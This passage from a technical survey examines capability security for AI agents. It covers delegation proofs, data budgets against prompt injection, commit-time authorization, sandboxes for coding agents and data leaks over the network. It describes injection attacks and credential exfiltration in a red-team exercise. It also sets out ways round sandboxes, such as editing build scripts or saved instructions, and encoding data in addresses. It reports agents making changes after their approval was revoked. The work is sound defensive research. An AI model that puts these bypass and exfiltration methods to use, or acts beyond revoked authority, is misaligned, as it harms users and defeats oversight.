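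| Linux | keep other programs away from the host's memory and passwords | **none known** for the whole kernel; seL4's proofs cover a different kernel |
| Processor | execute instructions as specified | proofs about models of some designs, **none known** for the office's machine |
| Mail service | deliver each message once, only to the given address | **none known** |

The language model isn't in the table because the guarantee doesn't depend on it. The office still relies on the model for a correct total, and on the model's provider to keep the invoices confidential. The model can't exploit Python's lack of encapsulation because it only sends text to the host, but that lack becomes a problem if the host loads somebody else's tool code into its own process, because that code could change `open` directly.

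Even if every part had a proof, someone would still have to show that the proofs fit together. Swasey and colleagues assume a language with private variables, while seL4's theorems are about processes and memory. A complete proof would have to connect the text of a tool call to the message that leaves the machine.

The dispatcher would be a good part of an agent's host to verify first. It has much the same job as Griotte's switcher, which accepts calls from untrusted code and runs only those that the caller is allowed to make. The switcher does little else, which is partly why it is small enough to verify. In an agent's host, the dispatcher often shares a process with code for logging, retries and plug-ins, and a fault in any of these can bypass its checks. Developers who want to verify it would first have to move it into a separate process that alone holds the references and passwords.

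## Non-amplification along delegations and chains of tool calls

An agent can start sub-agents, give them some of its capabilities, and pass the output of one tool to another. Non-amplification means that no sequence of delegations or tool calls yields authority that its sources did not have. The proof for delegations takes two steps. Tool calls are harder because the model can mix and reword data between calls, and rules about references don't restrict data.

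### An order on grants

A host that wants to give a sub-agent no more than its parent has must be able to compare two grants. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe a grant by its goal, the phase of the task, the resources, the kinds of effect and the number of uses. Leaving out goal and phase, a grant is a triple *G* = (*R*, *E*, *n*), and grants compare part by part:

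*G*′ ≤ *G* means *R*′ ⊆ *R*, *E*′ ⊆ *E* and *n*′ ≤ *n*

Attenuation means deriving a grant *G*′ ≤ *G* from *G*. The order ≤ is only partial, since neither a grant to read the payroll nor a grant to mail the accountant is weaker than the other.

Suppose the invoice assistant gives the March invoices to a sub-agent, which gives one file to another:

| Agent | Resources | Effects | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
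| Invoice assistant, *G*₀ | the invoice folder | read | 100 |
| March agent, *G*₁ | the March subfolder | read | 20 |
| File checker, *G*₂ | `march/acme.txt` | read | 1 |

The host refuses any delegation that breaks the rule *G*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *G*ᵢ. By induction, no grant in the chain exceeds the root grant *G*₀:

1. *G*₀ ≤ *G*₀.
2. If *G*ᵢ ≤ *G*₀, the host's rule gives *G*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *G*ᵢ, and therefore *G*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *G*₀.

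The proof is short because the host enforces at each step the property being proved for the whole chain. Making its two assumptions true is harder. The host must check every effect, which security engineers call complete mediation, and the labels in each grant must describe what the tools really do. If the March agent's "read" tool is actually a shell, the agent can still delete the folder even though the chain obeys the rule.

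The order also limits each sub-agent separately, not all of them together. An assistant with 100 reads could start ten sub-agents with 100 reads each. To limit the total, the host has to deduct each sub-agent's uses from its parent's allowance. The one-message mail object from E doesn't have this problem, because everyone who holds it shares one counter.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the chain theorem to skills, third-party extensions that an agent can install and that may call other skills. Each skill declares an access level for each type of resource, and a sub-skill's levels may not exceed its parent's. Bhardwaj calls the proof "immediate by induction". The accompanying tool, SkillFortify, analyses a skill's code before installation, but the sandbox that would enforce the levels while the skill runs exists only as a design.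 The levels are also coarse. Reading any file requires the same level of file-system access, so a sub-skill that needs one invoice can have the same level as a parent that reads the whole disk.

In Tallam (2026), *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, the host checks an action against the whole delegation chain, from the user to the agent that acts. Each link's set of capabilities must be a subset of the previous link's, and the host allows only what lies in the intersection of all the sets. If the subset rule holds at every link, the intersection equals the last set, but it can become smaller once capabilities expire. For example, a parent agent with a 30-minute capability could, after 25 minutes, give a sub-agent a new 30-minute one. Because the host checks the intersection, the sub-agent would lose access five minutes later, when the parent's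 capability expires.

Tallam argues for these properties from the design's structure but doesn't prove them formally. The claim that attenuation also rules out confused deputies needs qualification. In Hardy's case, intersecting the compiler's authority with the user's would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, because the user had no right to the statistics file either. In the invoice case, the intersection doesn't help because the stranger who wrote the injected line isn't part of the delegation chain.

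### A ceiling for an agent that changes

Agents change as they work. They save notes, load new skills and move from drafting a message to sending it, so the grant that suited the start of a task may later be too narrow or too broad. Zhang and Zhang let the active grant change, but only below a ceiling *B* that the user fixes at the start. If the system proposes a set of permitted effects at time *t*, the active set is

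*P*ₜ = *proposed*ₜ ∩ *B*

The system may always reduce the active set. The set can grow only if the agent meets conditions written into the grant, such as passing certain tests. A separate list specifies which changes to the agent or its task can occur while the grant remains valid. If the list doesn't allow a switch to another model, the host suspends the grant when the model changes, even if the agent asks for nothing new.

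The theorem says that every effect stays within a ceiling that a user set. For any action, the proof is a chain of inclusions:

actual effects ⊆ effects the host checked ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*

The host's check gives the middle inclusion, and the formula gives the last. The first inclusion is an assumption about the tools, and it fails if someone updates a tool to do more than the host knows. The theorem also assumes that every effect passes through the host, that the agent can't modify the host, and that delegated grants stay within a ceiling too.

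An agent's good behaviour doesn't tighten the bound. Suppose *B* allows Ana's assistant to mail the accountant and an outside auditor, but the host activates mail to the auditor only after 20 correct totals. An attacker who controls the model can make it produce them and then misuse the new permission. Zhang and Zhang, who present no measurements, conclude that evidence the agent can produce itself may make accidents less likely, but *B* remains the limit on an attack. A tighter limit requires something the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature.

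The ceiling limits effects but not the flow of information between them, so it doesn't prevent leaks that take two permitted calls, such as reading the payroll and then mailing it. Zhang and Zhang explicitly leave this to information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go.

### Budgets that travel with the data

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for such a combination of individually permitted calls. The system is a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers that gives every piece of data a budget, the set of uses still allowed for it. Each use pairs an operation with a scope, such as sending data to web addresses with a certain prefix. Permission for a scope includes every narrower scope.

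The proxy follows three rules:

- Data from a source *o* starts with the budget Init(*o*), which the operator sets.
- If a tool *t* turns inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the new budget is *B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ). Pass(*t*) is the operator's upper limit for anything the tool produces.
- A call to a sink goes through only if the use it requires is in the budget of every value that contributed to its arguments.

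Suppose an invoice may go only to the accountant, while the text of a web page may also be posted publicly. The agent merges the two:

```
B(invoice)   = { mail accountant }
B(web page)  = { mail accountant, post publicly }
Pass(merge)  = { mail accountant, post publicly }

B(merged)    = { mail accountant }
```

If the agent tries to post the merged text, the proxy blocks it because the budget doesn't include "post publicly". Translating or summarising the text first doesn't change this, since each further tool can only remove uses from the budget. The agent can still mail the merged text to the accountant.

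The model usually writes the arguments of a call itself, and the proxy can't determine which texts in the conversation influenced them. The proxy therefore also keeps a budget for the whole context and applies it to whatever the model writes. This budget is the intersection of the budgets of everything that has entered the context.

The theorem states that if ChainCaps allows a sink call without a special release, then

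required use ∈ Init(*o*) for every contributing source *o*

The proof is again by induction. Data from a source starts with its initial budget, and every later value gets the intersection of its inputs' budgets, which can't contain a use that any input lacked. So if one source forbids public posting, no value derived from it can be posted publicly.

The theorem covers only contributions visible to the proxy. If the merge tool secretly adds a line from the payroll, the intersection leaves out the payroll's budget. Jiang and colleagues assume that all relevant calls pass through the proxy and that the manifests, the policy files for the tools, identify sources and sinks correctly. They exclude malicious tool servers, covert channels and side effects in the operating system.

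Jiang and colleagues contrast budgets with systems that give each value one label, such as a level of secrecy. To distinguish every subset of *m* sinks, such a system needs 2ᵐ labels, while a budget needs only *m* bits. This mainly helps the people who write the policy, because a computer can also store any one of the 2ᵐ labels in *m* bits. A budget is a label that lists permitted sinks, so ChainCaps is a form of information-flow control.

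### How well the budgets work, and when they shrink too far

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones, with three runs of each:

| Model | Successful attacks, without → with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% → 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% → 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% → 3.6% | 96% |
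| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% → 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% → 0.0% | 96% |

The tasks concentrate on harmful combinations, so the rates without a defence don't predict how often ordinary office work goes wrong. Some of the attacks that still succeeded wrote a script to run later or sent data through a shell, where the proxy couldn't track it.

The ChainCaps evaluation also replayed the recorded attacks against simplified versions of two other defences: Fides, which labels data, and PFI, which isolates tool calls from each other. On GPT-5.1's runs, ChainCaps blocked 59.5 percent, the simplified Fides 16.1 percent and the simplified PFI 10.1 percent. ChainCaps's figure looks low next to the live results, but all the percentages in this comparison fit a total of 168 attack runs per model, so they probably include runs in which the model never attempted the forbidden call.

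The quality of the manifests made a larger difference in a separate test. With manifests written by experts, ChainCaps blocked every attack and completed every ordinary task. With manifests written from a checklist, it blocked 90.9 percent of attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3 percent and failed half of the ordinary tasks. These percentages would fit a test with as few as eleven attacks, so only the large gap between the naive manifests and the other two kinds is informative. An operator who forgets to list a sink, or gives a source too broad a budget, loses protection even though the theorem still holds.

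Correct manifests can still make the agent less useful. Once the assistant has read an invoice, its context budget is {mail accountant}, and the proxy refuses to post even the unchanged web page. If it also reads the payroll, which may go only to the payroll office, the context budget is empty and the assistant can't send anything.

ChainCaps wrongly refused 45 percent of a set of difficult ordinary tasks. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20 percent. The reset is safe only if the host also clears the conversation, because otherwise the model can repeat the invoice. An operator can also release data with a signed, single-use token that is valid only for one request and for data with one particular history. Like the unsealer in E, the token amplifies authority by design, so the theorem does not cover calls that use one.

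### Provenance and the user's request

The budget for the whole context is crude because it treats everything the model has read as a source of everything it writes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, trace data more selectively. Their system compares the arguments of each tool call with values it has already seen and records the connections in a graph. It then checks the call in two ways:

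- The path check looks for a route through the graph from protected data or untrusted text to an effect that the deployment labels unsafe. If it finds one, it proposes a way to cut the route, usually by blocking the call.
- The effect check compares the call's effects with capabilities that fixed code derives from the user's request. These limit the purpose, resources, arguments, number of uses and time.

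Suppose the deployment labels outgoing mail unsafe, and Ana asks the assistant to mail the invoice total to the accountant. The total comes from an untrusted invoice, so the path check flags the mail for blocking. The effect check allows the mail because Ana asked for exactly this message to this person.

Li and colleagues describe two configurations that treat this case differently. PACE-C keeps the block, and they prove that data then can't complete a recorded route from a protected source to an unsafe effect, provided the graph represents every link and the host carries out the cut. A similar result covers untrusted text. PACE-P restores a blocked call if the effect check accepts it, so it sends the total, and the guarantee about routes no longer applies to that call. All the experiments use PACE-P.

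A test of the parts with the model Qwen-3.8-27B shows why the designers allow this. These are the results on a subset of AgentDojo:

| Defence | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check alone | 0% | 13.6% |
| Effect check alone | 0% | 64.6% |
| Complete PACE-P | 0% | 67.2% |

The path check alone stops most useful work, because agents often have to act on something they have just read. The effect check alone stops as many attacks here, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the complete system showed no security benefit over smaller combinations in this study. On a subset of another benchmark, AgentDyn, the complete system halved the share of completed tasks, from 66.7 to 33.3 percent.

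In the main tests, across eight benchmarks and three model families, PACE-P had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, the task-completion score fell by at most about three points. A search for new attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 AgentDojo cases without a defence and in none against PACE-P, although with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as 11.4 percent.

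The tracing can also miss connections. PACE recognises a protected value in certain fixed encodings, but not after the model has translated, paraphrased or split it, and the theorem doesn't cover text that the model has recomposed. ChainCaps covers paraphrases through its context budget, but this causes more wrong refusals. Under both ChainCaps and PACE-P, a false total can still reach the accountant.

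### Authority that ends before the effect

Permission can be withdrawn after it is checked but before the action it allows. For example, Ana approves a payment, the host confirms that the approval exists, Ana withdraws it, and the bank then makes the payment. A caretaker in E has the same gap, because it checks its switch when it forwards a message, not when the mail service sends the mail. The gap can last longer in Tallam's design, because each link records what the delegator held at the moment of delegation. If the delegator later loses a right, the sub-agent keeps it until it expires.

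*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) identifies 17 published security advisories about three agent products in which an approval didn't cover what the agent did. In 12 of them, the product did more than the approval allowed, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a relevant change. For instance, if an OpenClaw user approved a command that runs a script, the approval still worked after someone had rewritten the script.

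The remedy, commit-time authorization, moves the decisive check into the component that makes the effect permanent, such as the bank's payment service. In one indivisible step, this component looks for a complete, current justification of the exact effect and then carries it out. A justification has five parts:

- an approval that is still in force
- the facts it relied on, such as a version number
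- any preliminary steps, now finished
- a match between the request and the approved effect
- a workflow path that nobody has cancelled

A service may leave out the facts, preliminary steps or workflow path if its policy doesn't need them.

All the parts must belong to the same justification, because combining genuine parts of different ones can create authority that nobody gave. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to a support ticket at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. A service that checks each part separately finds that approval 3 is in force and that approval 4 is for the current version, so it makes the change even though no valid approval covers version 8.

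Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that in every run of the model, each permanent effect had a complete justification at the moment it happened. The proof assumes that no write bypasses the protected component and that checking and writing form one step. If the policy also requires the version, issuers are honest, and every justification has a unique identifier, then the approval was also given for the current version. Counterexamples, also checked in Lean, show that a component relying on an earlier check can make a change after the owner has revoked the approval. The proofs treat signatures as unforgeable and don't cover the actual Python services, crash recovery, or relevant facts missing from the policy.

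The agents themselves often didn't notice lost authority. In one study, their instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. The owner then withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions partway through the task. The table counts the runs, out of 36, in which the agent made the change anyway:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
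|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

In the runs that its provider's filter didn't refuse, Claude Fable 5 also made most of the changes when it got no signal and none after a notice. Some of the silent changes were invisible to the agent, so it couldn't have avoided those errors. Of Qwen's 15 errors in the notice condition, 12 happened because it requested the preparation and the final write together, before the notice could arrive. Protected services made none of the unauthorised changes, but this only confirms that the implementation works, since the test judged the changes by the same rule they enforced.

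The check is harder when approvals and payments belong to different services, because neither can lock the other's records. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation that works once, for one exact effect, and expires after a time τ. If each service's clock is off by at most ε, the payment service can use the reservation no later than τ + 2ε after it was issued. Until then, the reservation stays valid even if the owner revokes the approval.

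A short lifetime reduces this risk but can block legitimate work. In a test where 16 workers changed separate records through one client program, almost none of the changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit. When each worker had its own process, about 96 percent finished within that limit and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. If the bank used reservations with a 300-millisecond limit, Ana's withdrawal could come too late by up to that limit plus the clock error.

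## Filesystems and shells

Data can bypass a proxy such as ChainCaps through a shell, but coding agents can hardly work without a shell. They search source files, compile code and run tests, mostly by writing command lines for programs much older than the agents. These programs find nearly everything they use by name, so a host can't just give them a few references.

### What a single command needs

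A path such as `/home/ana/payroll/march.txt` is a global name, and a shell command opens it with the ambient authority of Ana's account. When the assistant runs `grep total march.txt` to search an invoice in another directory, `grep` could also open the payroll file.

Removing this authority usually breaks the program, because even small programs open files that their users never mention. In *SHILL*, Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues (2014) found that `cat` needs eight capabilities for libraries and configuration files, beyond those for the program itself, its input and its output. In their sandbox, the OCaml compiler failed until it could read a directory of OCaml libraries, and then a related tool failed because it couldn't write to `/tmp`. Other programs look for settings and credentials in fixed places, such as `~/.gitconfig` or `~/.aws/credentials`.

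If a permitted folder contains a symbolic link, a path that seems to stay inside the folder may lead out of it. A host that checks the path before following the link may therefore approve the path and then open a file outside the folder.

Directory references, like the preopened directories of Capsicum and WASI, remove much of this problem. Shill, a scripting language by Moore and colleagues, accepts only one path component at a time. A script with a capability for a folder can look up `alice` in it, but not `alice/dog.jpg` or `../bob`. To go deeper, it needs a capability for each folder on the way.

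FreeBSD's calls for deleting, linking and renaming files didn't fully fit this scheme because they took a descriptor for the folder but a name for the file. Another process could swap the file just before the call. Moore and colleagues added calls that also take a descriptor for the file. The new delete call removes a name only if it still refers to the file the descriptor refers to.

### Scripts that declare their files and rights

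Shill has two kinds of script, ambient and capability-safe. An ambient script has the user's full authority, but it can do little more than open files by path and call functions from capability-safe scripts. A capability-safe script starts with no authority, receives capabilities only as arguments, and can't import ambient scripts.

Every function that a capability-safe script offers to others has a contract, which lists the resources it needs and the operations it may perform on them. A contract for the invoice task could look like this:

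```
provide total_invoices :
  {invoices : dir(+contents, +lookup with {+read}),
   result   : file(+append)} → void;
```

The function may list the invoice folder, read the files it finds there and add text to one result file. It can't change an invoice or look inside subfolders, because anything it looks up comes with only the right to read. It can't use the network, because the contract doesn't include a capability to create connections.

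The runtime enforces the contract by wrapping each argument in a proxy, much like the read-only wrapper in E. If the script attempts an operation the contract doesn't allow, the runtime stops it and reports which part of the program broke the contract. Ana can therefore read a few lines of contract instead of the whole script, but she does have to read them, because the author of a malicious script also writes its contract.

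Shill scripts start ordinary programs in a sandbox. A kernel module records which rights each sandbox has to each file, and an operation succeeds only if both these rights and the user's normal permissions allow it. Unlike Capsicum, Shill doesn't require changes to the programs. Instead of listing the eight extra files that `cat` needs by hand, a script can use a wallet, which is a bundle of capabilities. Library functions determine which shared libraries a program needs and look for them in folders that the user has granted.

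Sandboxed programs get weaker guarantees than Shill scripts do:

- A script can't move to a parent folder. Many programs would break under this rule, so the sandbox lets them look up `..` but gives them no new rights to the folder they reach.
- A script can have the right to append to a log without the right to overwrite it. The kernel framework has a single check for both, so a sandboxed program must have both rights or neither.
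- The sandbox doesn't check reads and writes on devices such as a terminal.
- A sandboxed program that accepts paths from its clients can still become a confused deputy, although only within the rights of its sandbox.

### Four case studies and their cost

Moore and colleagues wrote Shill scripts for four tasks:

| Task | Lines in capability-safe script | Of these, contract | Lines in ambient script |
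|---|---|---|---|
| Grade students' programs | 78 | 6 | 16 |
| Download, build, install and remove the Emacs editor | 91 | 45 | 114 |
| Run the Apache web server | 30 | 20 | 27 |
| Search 15,376 source files for a string | 60 | 11 | 9 |

The first version of the grading task runs an existing 61-line Bash script in a single sandbox. This protects the server from the students' programs, but it doesn't stop one student's program from accessing other students' submissions. The second version, written in Shill, prevents this by running each submission in its own sandbox. In the Emacs script, only the download function can reach the network, and only the install function can write to the installation folder.

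Most tasks took no more than 1.21 times as long with Shill as without it. The exceptions were downloading Emacs, which took 1.73 times as long, searching the source files (6.01 times) and uninstalling Emacs (6.61 times). The uninstall still took only 0.82 seconds, of which 0.65 went into starting Racket, the language on which Shill is built. The search was slow because it started more than 15,000 sandboxes, each for a very short job. Grading started over 5,000 sandboxes but took only 1.13 times as long, because most of the time went into compiling and testing the programs.

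These delays would hardly matter to an agent that runs a few commands a minute. Deciding who writes the ambient script is harder, because that script turns paths into capabilities. If a misled model writes it, the model can open the payroll there and pass it on under an accurate contract. The host or the user would have to write the script instead, and as with any other grant, they would have difficulty knowing in advance what the task needs.

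### Sandboxes around coding agents

Current coding agents draw a coarser line. Instead of declaring the files for each command, they put all commands into the same process sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three versions:

- On claude.ai, the model's code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and has no access to the user's files.
- Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the developer's own machine. It can put shell commands into a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.
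- Claude Cowork, for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine that contains a folder the user has selected. The host can make this folder read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. Passwords stay in the host's keychain.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar sandbox. By default it lets commands write to the workspace (the current project's folder) and, according to OpenAI, keeps network access off. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes the two kernel mechanisms that the sandbox uses on Linux. Landlock restricts file access, and seccomp blocks the system calls for network connections.

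The operating system has to enforce these restrictions because the agent's host can inspect only the command line. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that a host can inspect a tool call before it runs but can't monitor the processes that the call starts. For example, a rule that permits `find` also lets it delete files with `rm`, because `find` can run other programs on the files it matches. A sandbox also restricts the programs that `find` starts.

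NVIDIA's security team divides its advice into mandatory and recommended controls. The table compares some of them with the defaults that Anthropic documents for Claude Code's sandbox:

| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Claude Code's sandbox, once switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections to arbitrary sites | mandatory | yes, a new domain normally needs approval |
| Block writes outside the workspace | mandatory | yes, apart from a temporary folder |
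| Block writes to configuration files | mandatory | yes, for a fixed list of paths |
| Block reads outside the workspace | recommended | no, commands can read almost the whole computer |
| Sandbox the agent's other tools and helper programs | recommended | no, the sandbox covers only shell commands |
| Keep passwords and keys from the agent | recommended | only those the user lists |

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, the built-in file tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain events) still run outside it. If Ana blocks shell commands from reading the payroll, the built-in file reader may still open it because it follows separate rules. To put everything inside one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the entire Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine.

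The broad read access is a serious weakness. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The model sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only the environment can stop such an attack, by keeping the credentials out of the model's reach and blocking the connection. Defences that look for deviations from the user's wishes would not help, because the request came from the user.

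Claude Code can also let a command use a credential without seeing it. The command sees a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to sites that the user has allowed. A stranger who obtains the placeholder can't use it, but an attacker who steers the agent through an injection can, as with a number in the host's table of references.

### Approval prompts and habituation

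Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely and asked the user before each write, shell command or network connection. Users approved about 93 percent of these prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were much more critical of larger decisions and rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented.

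Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. In the announcement, Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If testers who clicked quickly reached more prompts, part of the decline may be due to differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic published the figures to support a change to its own product. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6 percent is too low for a host to rely on prompts to stop an attack.

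Users also turn off permission prompts. About half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Such a rule can also let a command run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may try to run it again outside. Anthropic warns that a rule that approves the command also approves the retry, without prompting the user. An administrator can forbid these retries.

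Confining an agent more tightly lets it ask for permission less often. Claude Code showed 84 percent fewer permission prompts with the sandbox. Another way to reduce prompts is to have a model approve or block actions. Claude Code's auto mode passes riskier actions to a classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17 percent of the actions in an earlier test, which used 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what its user wanted. In most of these misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The classifier makes a harmful command less likely to run, but it does not reduce the authority of a command that gets through.

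### The bound that remains for a permitted command

Suppose an agent holds a few object capabilities and may also run an external program. Let *O* be the effects that the capabilities allow, and *S* the effects that the sandbox allows the program and its child processes. Leaving aside other programs that act on the results, the agent's authority has this limit:

authority ⊆ *O* ∪ *S*

Without a sandbox, *S* is everything Ana's account can do. For a simple program with fixed arguments, someone could study the code and prove a tighter limit. But an interpreter, a build tool or `find` has no tighter limit than *S*, because whoever chooses the arguments or the input files can choose what the program does.

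Type-based guarantees also depend on the sandbox. If TACIT's command allowlist includes `grep`, the agent can use it to read a classified contract unless the sandbox hides the contract's folder from `grep`.

The guarantees about individual objects still hold, but they don't cover a second route through the command, such as sending mail with a password that the sandbox lets the command read.

To rely on *S*, the host needs a correct kernel and a sandbox that the confined program can't reconfigure. It also has to check what the permitted paths refer to, because some paths on Unix systems refer to running programs instead of stored data. For example, `/var/run/docker.sock` connects to Docker, which manages containers and has far-reaching rights over the machine, so a sandbox that permits this path in effect permits access to the whole computer.

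### Files that other programs trust

The limit changes again when a program outside the sandbox acts on a file from inside it. Suppose the agent may write only to a project folder, and the folder contains a script, `build.sh`, that Ana runs in her own terminal. In the access graph, this adds one edge from the terminal to the script:

```
agent          -> project folder -> build.sh
Ana's terminal -> build.sh                      (new edge)
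Ana's terminal -> everything Ana's account can reach
```

The graph has the same shape as the shared-log graph, except that the terminal executes the file's contents. If an injection makes the agent add a line to `build.sh`, that line runs with Ana's full authority the next time she builds the project. The sandbox has still worked as specified, because the agent wrote only to a file it was allowed to write.

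How much the agent gains depends on the program that reads the file. For a program *P* outside the sandbox and a file *f* that the agent can write, let *E*(*P*, *f*) be the effects that the contents of *f* can make *P* cause. The full limit is then

authority ⊆ *O* ∪ *S* ∪ all the sets *E*(*P*, *f*)

Some of these sets are tiny and others are as large as the account:

| File | Program that reads it later | What its contents can cause |
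|---|---|---|
| A text file with the invoice total | a text editor | the editor displays a false total |
| `build.sh` | Ana's terminal | anything Ana's account can do |
| `.bashrc`, which a shell runs when it starts | each new shell | anything Ana's account can do |
| The agent's own settings | the agent's host | new permissions, or commands outside the sandbox |
| The agent's saved instructions | the agent in its next session | any action that session's grant allows |

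The last row applies even to an agent whose files nobody else uses. If an injection gets into the agent's saved instructions, the agent loads it again each time it starts, possibly with a broader grant than before.

In an SC Media commentary, the head of Pillar Security describes seven cases in popular coding tools where trusted software outside a sandbox interacted with a restricted agent and the intended boundary failed.

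Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to a list of protected paths, even inside the workspace. The list includes the agent's settings, shell startup files, the settings folders of common code editors, and the parts of a Git repository that can start programs. Users can't exempt a single path without switching off all of the sandbox's file restrictions. NVIDIA wants the same strictness for every tool the agent has, so that a configuration file can only be changed by a person editing it directly. Claude Code's own file tools run outside the sandbox, where Anthropic relies on permission checks instead. These checks never approve writes to protected paths automatically unless the user has made a bypass available, but a tired user may still approve such a write when asked.

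A list of protected paths depends on somebody thinking of every sensitive name, the same weakness that Hardy's compiler had with its billing file. The list also can't include `build.sh` if the user wants the agent to repair the build. In a similar case from Claude Code's documentation, Docker's commands don't work in the sandbox, so a user may allow `docker compose` to run outside it. But `docker compose` reads its instructions from a file in the project folder, which the agent can edit before running the command.

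Ana can remove the edge by running the build in the same sandbox as the agent, where a line the agent adds gives it no access it didn't already have. This works for compiling and testing, but publishing the finished program needs a password that the agent shouldn't have, so that step has to run somewhere else. If it runs a script from the project folder, someone has to read the agent's changes to the script first, and will be tempted to skim them as users skim prompts. A safer publishing step uses a fixed script that the agent can't change and that uploads the finished program without running it. The agent then can't misuse the password through the script, but it can still put harmful code into the program that Ana's customers will run.

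## The network and the open web

A fixed publishing script needs a connection to one server, and a host can grant exactly that. An agent that compares suppliers has to open pages that neither Ana nor the host knows in advance. The simplest grant for this is a tool such as `fetch(address)`, which requests any web page and returns its text. In the access graph, it connects the agent to everyone who runs a server:

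```
supplier agent -> fetch -> any server -> whoever runs it
```

Anyone can rent a server, including the stranger who wrote the injected text. The agent is still formally confined, but the channel that the host gave it can reach anyone who has one, so the confinement no longer limits who can learn what the agent has read.

### What a read-only request carries out

Developers often describe `fetch` as read-only because it changes nothing on the page. The requested address is itself a message to the server, though. Suppose the agent may request any address of this form:

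```
https://shop.example/p/<20 characters>
```

If the model chooses each character freely from an alphabet of 64, each one carries 6 bits, because 64 = 2⁶. The whole address carries

20 × log₂ 64 = 20 × 6 = 120 bits

That is room for four eight-digit account numbers of about 27 bits each. The server's owner can read them in the log even if the agent gets back only an error page. With 2,000 free characters, a request carries 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes, and the agent can make many requests. A host that blocks connections but allows lookups of server names leaves a smaller channel, because a lookup can pass the name to whoever runs that domain.

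An agent can leak data through its choice of links even if the host forbids it from writing its own addresses. If an attacker's page has 1,024 links, each click carries 10 bits, and three clicks are enough for the account number. Choices in forms also reveal information. *AgentTell* (2026) studies this with pages that ask, for example, which company's login the user already has. In Lampson's terms, these are all legitimate channels, not covert ones, because the tool is meant to request pages.

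### Lists of permitted hosts

A proxy outside the sandbox can refuse connections to any server that isn't on a list. If the list contains only Ana's three suppliers, the agent can't send anything directly to the stranger's server. But it also can't discover a fourth supplier until somebody adds one, so Ana loses open-ended research, which may be the reason she wanted an agent.

Restricting an agent's access by server is also coarse. A shop's site may hold both Ana's private orders and public reviews, and an agent with access to both can copy an order into a review without contacting any other server. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an agent whose authority specified which operation of a booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. A list of allowed hosts controls only which services an agent can reach, so another mechanism has to limit what it may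 do there.

### Single operations and credential brokers

The host could replace `fetch` with a reference to one operation of one service, such as `price(item)`. If the supplier's catalogue has 1,000 items, each call sends the supplier at most about 10 bits. If the operation returns only a number, the answer can't contain an instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limits on arguments, such as the recipient, query or amount, and on how much of a result reaches the model.

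The drawback is that someone has to write and maintain every operation, and no operation will exist for a question nobody foresaw. PAuth instead derives the calls a task needs from the task's wording. Tallam (2026) reports in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that PAuth completed every harmless task in its tests and raised a warning for every injected attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that the wording can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may yield a broader grant than the user intended.

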